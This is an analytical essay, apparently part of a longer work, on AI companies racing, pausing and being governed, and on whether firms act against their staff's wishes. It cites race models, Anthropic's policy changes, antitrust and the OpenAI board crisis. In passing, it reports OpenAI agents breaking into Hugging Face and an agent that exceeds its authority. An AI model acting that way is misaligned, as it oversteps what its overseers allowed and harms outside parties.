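A company can again diverge from its staff if they think it should slow whatever its rivals do, or if they and the executives disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose the executives put L at 1 and the staff put it at 10. The executives would race even if they were sure the rival was slowing, while the staff would slow if they saw more than a one in five chance that the rival was slowing. If an evaluator confirmed that the rival had slowed, executives who raced anyway would be acting against the wishes of nearly all their staff.

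The Anthropic and OpenAI staff who wanted to stop further training may have wanted their own company to stop alone or every company to stop together. Whether they disagreed with their employers depends on which they wanted. A staff poll could find out by asking whether all developers should slow down, whether their own company should slow down if its rivals verifiably do, and whether it should slow down alone.

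### A model of the race

Companies can also cut safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

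A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe, so it also loses ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If this value exceeds 1, every team chooses total safety.

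With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Each team has an 8 per cent chance of winning without a disaster. If all five took full precautions, each would have a 20 per cent chance. Every team would prefer that, but a team that took more precautions alone would reduce its chance to below 8 per cent.

The danger also depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins but has to cut its safety enough to deter the second-strongest from trying to overtake it. Its safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is only 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The next table keeps μ = 2 and e = 1.

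| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. But if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless team will win. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. For five teams that know nobody's capability, halving e cuts the chance of disaster from the 60 per cent in the table to 20 per cent.

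The race model's finding about information is consistent with the assurance game because the two involve different kinds of information. In the race model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while in the assurance game, a company finds it easier to slow when it has evidence that its rival has slowed. An evaluator should therefore confirm that a company is keeping to its safeguards and its agreed pace, but be careful about revealing how close the company is to its next model.

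### Objections and later models

The race model assumes that precautions only slow a team down. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams might need some safety precautions to make their AI effective. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra supports this, because customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its authority. Precautions of that kind would raise a team's score in the model. The objection is weaker for dangers that customers never notice, such as an AI that would help someone make a biological weapon.

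The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that companies develop AI over many rounds, and that those that ignore safety save money and move faster but bear the risk themselves. A careful company then has a reason to stay careful even if its rivals don't. Real incidents seem to fall between these two assumptions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed that company, but OpenAI also lost weeks of work.

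The model also gives each team a single set of preferences, so it can't represent a company whose owners want to win and whose engineers would rather be safe. It can explain why an industry is reckless, but we can't use it to tell whether any company in that industry is overruling its members.

Recent papers reach different conclusions about how hard it is to escape the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work. In this model, being first brings a sizeable advantage, and the players deploy their systems early however large the shared catastrophe might be. The assurance game shows how this can happen, since the size of a shared loss doesn't change the choice of a company that is sure its rival will race.

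*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects it. It argues that racing increases several risks, that the prize may be smaller than the racers expect, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. If so, racing may not be in a racer's own interest, and the situation may be closer to the assurance game. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how large each side thinks the danger and the prize are, and whether it expects its rivals to respond to restraint.

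### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

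Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone.

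An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
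| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to race is likely to be strongest. The commitment in the second row suits the assurance game, since Anthropic promises to be careful if the others are. But it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were three competitors, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of having strong measures, the chance that all three had them would be only about 50 per cent.

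In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the policy change wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treated the change as a question of trust because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous.

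Both points have some merit. A company that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do gives them no reason to be careful, while a conditional promise does. But a conditional promise works only if rivals believe it, and Anthropic made itself harder to believe by withdrawing an earlier pledge before the situation it feared had arisen.

The new policy is not clear evidence of divergence. Under its rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. No public record shows what most staff thought. They may have wished that every company would pause and also agreed that Anthropic should not promise to pause alone.

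### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He worried that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

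His plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. If the companies are in an assurance game, the evaluators could give them the evidence they need that others are cooperating. Limits on progress would need enforcement if the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma.

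Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

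Governments were less receptive. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and the state newspaper China Daily objected that a global framework without China would not be global, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. On 29 September, the developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Amodei later said the accord advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators. It may help companies trust one another, but because it is voluntary, it cannot hold back a company that gains by racing regardless of what the others do.

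### The pauses of 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed down alone, which a developer in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would not do. It paused some reinforcement learning and, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an article by the law firm Holland & Knight, also slowed its wider development work and paused work on Astra.

Anthropic's delay is a better test because it did not follow an emergency. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and said no incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance,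 and more than 100 other employees were following. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

These decisions count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for any developer to slow down, but they are weaker evidence that one could slow down for long. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time. It would take about nine such delays to add up to one year, the lower end of what he had hoped for in September.

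The pauses may also have been in the companies' own interest. OpenAI had to prevent another break-in, and a company near the front of the field can lose a few weeks without falling far behind. In the race model with public capabilities, a team with a larger lead is safer for the same reason. A stronger test would be a company in third place delaying a model for six months while the leaders carried on.

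### What antitrust law allows

Companies that agree to slow AI development together could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements, including bare agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal whatever their effects, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. An agreement to slow development could count as a limit on output, and a safety justification would then probably not make it legal. The firm thinks a court would treat companies differently if they invested jointly in safety research but set their own timetables.

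The legal risk of a pause depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves to it. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes one scheme. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until they understand the danger and have dealt with it. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security.

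Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action could deter even beneficial cooperation. Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs accused the companies of agreeing to slow development and so reducing the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs traced the alleged agreement to the July letter, in which staff had asked the government for help. Altman said companies did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin giving the public more confidence in their safety.

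Companies therefore face less legal risk in sharing evidence of their own restraint than in binding one another to it. A company can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals, which could be enough in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, companies would need the kind of binding agreement that carries the greatest legal risk. The government could instead impose the limit by law, and the companies would then need no agreement with one another.

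### The proposals of November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for such a law. Under his proposal, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. An Axios story republished in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that the United States had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since the first essay.

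David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that they could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses making small custom models could not. A law could partly answer this objection by applying only to the most powerful models, although safety advocates worry about smaller ones too.

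Voluntary inspection has also fallen short of what companies promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but said the companies were not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who see only part of a company's work can't assure its rivals that it has slowed down.

### Whether "we must race" serves the company

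A developer that says its rivals force it to race may simply want to win. The claim is convenient because racing would also please investors, and outsiders can't observe what the rivals would have done if the company had slowed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial incentives could make AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thought a company in that position should not be trusted to set the industry's pace. The leading company can profit from a general slowdown as well as from a race, because a slowdown may protect its lead.

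But self-interest does not make the description of the race false, since the prisoner's dilemma assumes that each company gains by racing. Amodei has asked for a law that could stop his own company's training, and he announced the six-week delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Both actions make it harder to dismiss everything he says as marketing, although the company had just raised $81.3 billion and could afford to wait.

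Amodei also argues that a careful leader can start a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as on safety, and that this isn't worthwhile if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

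We can test the claim that a company has to race by asking what it would do if all its rivals verifiably stopped. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but also because AI has great benefits and he believes companies can build it safely. The last two reasons would still apply if every rival stopped, so competition is only part of his case for continuing.

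Employees who would rather slow down may support racing only because executives tell them that a rival is close behind and won't stop. If the executives are exaggerating, the company has won its employees' agreement by misleading them. It could guard against this by letting embedded evaluators tell staff directly whether the evidence about rivals supports the executives' claims, without revealing the rivals' secrets.

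## When those in control overrule the rest

In many apparent cases of divergence, the people who control the organisation want what it does, and only the staff reject it. If the chief executive in the invented case read the safety panel's three objections and approved the release anyway, that decision explains the result without a theory of voting or silence. The company still acted against its panel, but a secret poll or a better form would not have stopped it.

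### What owners, managers and staff stand to gain

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Anthropic notes in a description of its governance that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that directors often receive part of their pay in shares. This pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Customers, workers and suppliers can at least bargain with a company, but the general public usually can't.

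Suppose a company worth $10 billion is considering a risky release. The release has an 80 per cent chance of doubling the company's value and a 20 per cent chance of causing an accident that bankrupts it and does $50 billion of damage to outsiders. The company's expected value after the release is 0.8 × $20 billion = $16 billion, so shareholders gain $6 billion on average, while outsiders lose 0.2 × $50 billion = $10 billion. On average, the release does more harm than good, but shareholders profit because they can't lose more than their shares are worth.

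An employee who receives only a salary gains little if the release succeeds and has a one in five chance of losing their job. An employee who also owns $2 million in shares has an expected gain of $1.2 million on them (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter of the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how salaried staff tend to prefer stable strategies, while shares give them a reason to accept more risk. Managers also have reputations and positions to protect, which could make them bolder or more cautious.

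Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the release. More safety testing would not settle their dispute.

### When control is enough of an explanation

An investigator would need evidence that the people who could have stopped a decision privately wanted it to show that control explains the decision. Emails from before the decision are better evidence than speeches made afterwards. In the invented company of 915 people, the board's six-to-one support would explain the release, even though two thirds of the members opposed it.

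A change of chief executive can also help show why a company has a policy. If the new chief executive reverses it while the staff, rules and rivals stay the same, the previous chief executive's wishes were probably decisive. If several chief executives in a row dislike the policy but all continue it, the company's rules or competitors are more likely to be the cause.

An investigator also has to find out who is really in control, because it may not be the people at the top of the organisation chart. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

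### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money but left the nonprofit's board in charge. Fortune (2023) reports that investors, like employees, had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's founding charter "always comes first". The directors had a duty to the mission of developing AI that benefits everyone, but no duty to increase profits.

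On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a timeline published by DeepLearning.AI, the board told Microsoft shortly afterwards, while OpenAI's management team learned of the dismissal from the public announcement. By the end of the day, Brockman, three senior researchers and dozens of other staff had resigned. On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive.

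The next day, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of about 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed by that evening, though other accounts put the figure at about 95 per cent. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter and said he deeply regretted his part in removing Altman. OpenAI's investors were also working to bring Altman back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

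Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff.

For those five days, OpenAI looked like a clear case of divergence. It was also the reverse of the usual story, in which cautious staff oppose ambitious bosses. The board, which held the safety mandate, had made a formal decision that nearly all the staff rejected, and the staff got it overturned even though they had no vote.

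Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the aim of removing Altman was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises reports that the board acted because it thought Altman had misled its members, for instance by making one director falsely believe that another wanted Toner removed. An investigation later concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Because the decision was not about whether a particular model was safe, the crisis shows that the board could not enforce its judgement of the chief executive, but not that staff would have forced through a dangerous release.

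### Why almost everyone signed

The staff may have been protecting the value of their shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that employees had rarely been able to sell their shares, and that after the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of planned purchases and considering valuing the company's shares at zero. The sale that went ahead after Altman's return valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier price would have been worth about $2.8 million.

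The letter gave a different reason. Personnel Today quotes its claim that the directors were "incapable of overseeing" OpenAI and lacked competence, judgement and care for its mission and employees. Someone with no shares could easily have concluded the same after seeing the board dismiss a chief executive without warning other managers. PYMNTS reports that even Shear, whom the board chose, said the process had seriously damaged trust. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, apparently did not sign the letter but called on the board to resign.

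Some people may also have signed because so many others had. Once more than 700 colleagues had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out, and might have had to explain themselves to a returning chief executive. The signers also said that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, so they would have risked little by threatening to leave. This could have been preference falsification on a large scale, but nobody polled the staff in secret to find out.

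The number of signatures suggests that the size of an employee's shareholding made little difference. If a quarter of the staff, about 190 people, had few shares, 88 per cent of them would have signed even if all 23 non-signers were in that group. Money could explain such a high figure only if these employees were worried about their jobs or about shares they expected to receive later. Distrust of the board probably mattered too, though the count isn't enough to tell how much.

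The staff's motives matter for anyone designing a safety board. If staff mainly distrusted the directors, the board might have kept their support by explaining its reasons and consulting senior managers first. If they were mainly protecting their shares, a better explanation would have changed little.

### The departures of 2024

By Transformer's count, eight people known for their concern about AI safety had left OpenAI in about three months by mid-May 2024. Sutskever and Leike were among them, as was Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He gave up his shares so that he would remain free to criticise it.

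Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which was trying to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, according to Transformer, but Leike said it had been "struggling for compute". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for quite some time before he left.

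Altman accepted the criticism in general terms, replying, "We have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it," according to TIME. He did not say in his reply how much computing power the team had received. OpenAI then closed the team and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

The executives' control over OpenAI is probably enough to explain this dispute. They decide how to divide the company's computing power, and Leike says they put products first. They might answer that every research team wants more computing power and that revenue from products pays for it. There is no sign that they privately agreed with Leike but were unable to act. The views of most other staff are unknown, so the case shows a safety team losing an argument with management, but may not show OpenAI diverging from its staff as a whole.

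### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a company has 1,000 small shareholders, each of whom would give up $50 to stop it polluting a river. A bidder who plans to pollute offers each of them $10 more than their shares are worth. A shareholder who sees only a 1 per cent chance of deciding the outcome values that chance at 50 cents, which is less than the $10 gain, and so sells. All 1,000 do the same, and the bidder pollutes the river against their wishes. Directors who foresee such a bid may start polluting first, to raise profits and keep control.

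*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders but overlooked a greater danger. AI developers need scarce researchers and huge amounts of computing power, and as young companies they paid for much of this with shares. The recipients, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", want profits as much as any shareholder does, but they can also cripple the company by leaving or withdrawing their services. In 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without Microsoft's servers and the staff, who threatened to leave.

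The chapter's explanation of what happened in the crisis is openly speculative, and it is weaker if staff signed mainly because they distrusted the board. The chapter also gives too little attention to people like Kokotajlo, who valued his freedom to speak more than his shares. But its general point doesn't depend on everyone being greedy. A board that can be defeated by a mass resignation has to keep the support of its staff, and large shareholdings make that harder when safety is expensive.

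One remedy the chapter proposes is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But such awards typically depend on results over about three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. Whoever measured safety would also have great influence over everyone's pay. The chapter suggests having an independent body measure it, similar to the trust Anthropic set up in 2023.

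### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may legally weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects against shareholders' profits. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make sure they do. The trust has five trustees, who choose their own successors and have no financial stake in the company. Directors appointed by the trust now make up a majority of the seven-member board, as Anthropic announced when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined it.

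Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic added another layer of control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven co-founders vote together through Founder LLC, a company that holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so four of them can decide.

| Who | Formal power | Financial interest |
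|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | About 10% of the company |
| Other employees | Special shares with votes on a few matters | Many own ordinary shares |
| Google and Amazon | No general vote on their special shares | Shares and large computing contracts |
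| Public investors | One vote per share | Shares |

This structure largely closes the route that Hart and Zingales described. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus warns investors that the founders' votes could make an unwanted takeover harder. Trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but they can replace the directors who can.

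Superstakeholders are harder to guard against. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. They run the company, and their wealth depends on it. At the offer price, the founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

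The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares to charity. This makes greed a less likely motive, but someone who plans to give away a fortune may still want it to be as large as possible. Concentrated control can also favour safety, because founders who can't be outvoted can delay a model's release even when other shareholders object.

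Suppliers have leverage too. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by thezvi's estimate. Google and Amazon gave up general voting rights on their special shares, but Anthropic would struggle to train its models without their data centres. However, it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it depends less on any single backer's next payment than a young company would.

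How the trustees would use their power is uncertain. The first five included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Recent appointees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The company and some large, long-term stockholders can hold the trustees to account by suing them, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders are unlikely to sue them for permitting something dangerous and profitable.

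The balance will shift towards the trust if the founders leave. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share and the employees' special shares disappear.

During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. Anthropic's rules are different, but if directors chosen by the trust dismissed Amodei over a safety dispute, the staff could still threaten to resign, and six other founders might lead them. The trust's board majority will be evidence that it controls the company only if that majority prevails over the founders on something that matters to them.

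### Control of OpenAI after 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed its cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The foundation initially held about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

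The nonprofit therefore has final formal authority, as it did in 2023. Its financial stake in the business could also make its directors more attentive to investors or more reluctant to slow the company down. Staff still own shares and can leave, so the superstakeholder argument applies at least as well to this structure as to the old one. A board that wanted to remove the chief executive would again need to persuade the staff.

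### How leaving and hiring change opinion

The departures of 2024 also shifted average opinion among the remaining staff. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees object to its course. Each year, 40 per cent of the objectors and 10 per cent of the others leave, and the company replaces them all. Only 15 per cent of the new hires object, because people who dislike the company's plans rarely apply.

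In the first year, 12 objectors and 7 others leave, and about 3 of the 19 replacements object, which leaves about 21 objectors. By the end of the second year there are about 15. If the rates stay the same, the number eventually settles at about 4, even though nobody has changed their mind and the company has not changed course.

Recruitment explains only part of the fall in the number of objectors. Even if 30 per cent of new hires objected, the same share as in the original staff, the number would drop to about 10 in the long run. The process can also end a divergence without anyone correcting the decision. With 60 objectors at the start and the original rates, about 40 remain after one year, so a course that most of the staff rejected now has majority support.

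OpenAI's history fits this pattern but doesn't establish the rates. Seven former employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they were worried OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Four of the eight people on Transformer's list apparently had not signed the letter supporting Altman, compared with about 3 per cent of all staff. The list covers only people known for their safety concerns, so it can't show how quickly other non-signers left. Dismissals have the same effect as resignations, whatever the reason, and OpenAI dismissed three more critics in October 2026.

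Staff moving between two rival companies can raise agreement at both. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. If people who think OpenAI is too reckless go to Anthropic, and people who think Anthropic is too cautious go to OpenAI, each company will be more united behind its own approach. The companies can't both be right where their approaches conflict, so agreement inside a company is weak evidence that its approach is sound.

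It is still some evidence. Employees see test results that outsiders don't, so if someone joined as a sceptic and changed their mind after studying them, outsiders have a reason to be less worried. A survey that recorded only current opinions would not show who had changed their mind.

A company could correct for some of the selection by asking former employees as well. In the example with 30 objectors, a poll of current staff after two years would find that 15 per cent object, while a poll of everyone who had worked there during those two years would find about 26 per cent. Former employees may have grievances or work for a rival, so the company should also keep a dated record of the objections staff raise while they work there. It could then check whether the objectors had changed their minds or left.

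## How these mechanisms differ from ordinary organisational failures

A record of past objections helps only if somebody objected. Before many disasters, most people involved thought the plan was sound or didn't know about the problem that ruined it. From outside, these ordinary failures can look just like divergence, because members say afterwards that they never wanted what happened.

### Getting used to a warning sign

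The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA had come to accept the fault. The designers expected that gas would never damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, calculated that the rings had a safety margin and judged the risk acceptable. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged rings, the judgement seemed sounder, until engineers expected damage that would once have alarmed them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

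Safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Even if the joint had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there would be about a 38 per cent chance (0.96²⁴) of 24 safe flights in a row. Standards can also drift when people compare each result with the previous one. If a developer lets each new model score 10 per cent higher on a hacking test than the last, after seven new models it will accept almost double the original score.

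Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which the division of work hides information without anyone intending it. Specialists summarise their doubts for managers, who summarise them again for their own superiors, and each reader has less time and knowledge than the one before.

Her evidence is one case studied in great depth. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA engineers had similarly grown used to foam falling off the fuel tank. But researchers study anomalies that ended in disaster and seldom hear about those that people rightly accepted, so these cases can't show how often getting used to a warning is a mistake.

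### Accidents in complicated systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents even if everyone works carefully. In these systems, small faults can combine in ways that operators don't expect (interactive complexity), and one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene (tight coupling). At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling because another instrument gave the false impression that the reactor had too much water.

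Perrow relied mainly on case studies, and it is hard to measure a system's complexity without being influenced by its past accidents. Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts pointed to aircraft carriers, whose crews run dangerous and complicated operations with few serious accidents. Perrow's theory is more useful for deciding where to expect surprises than for showing that a particular accident was unavoidable.

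### Agreeing too soon and sharing too little

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1972 that close-knit groups under pressure can value agreement so highly that they stop examining their plans. He called this groupthink. One of his main examples was President Kennedy's decision to back the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

Experiments have given the theory of groupthink little support. Matie Flowers (1977) found that student groups proposed fewer solutions when their leader stated a preference early, as Janis predicted, but groups of acquaintances did no worse than groups of strangers. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller (1993) reviewed the research and found that most of the support came from case studies written after the event. Roderick Kramer (1998) used records that Janis had not seen to argue that Kennedy's political calculations mattered more than his advisers' wish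 to agree. Leaders who speak first probably narrow a discussion, but people often use "groupthink" to mean only that a group made a bad decision.

The evidence on unshared information is much better. Suppose three reviewers all know the same two points in favour of a release, and each knows a different point against it. Each reviewer sees two points in favour and one against, and so supports the release. Together they know two points in favour and three against. This is the opposite of the three judges' problem, because every member privately supports a decision that the group's combined knowledge counts against.

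Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) gave groups of four students a similar task, choosing among three candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When each student knew only some of his good points, 18 per cent did. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies and found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups with full information.

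Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each of four people has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one. The laboratory results may exaggerate the problem, because real committees can ask for documents and meet again, which the students could not do.

### Four questions

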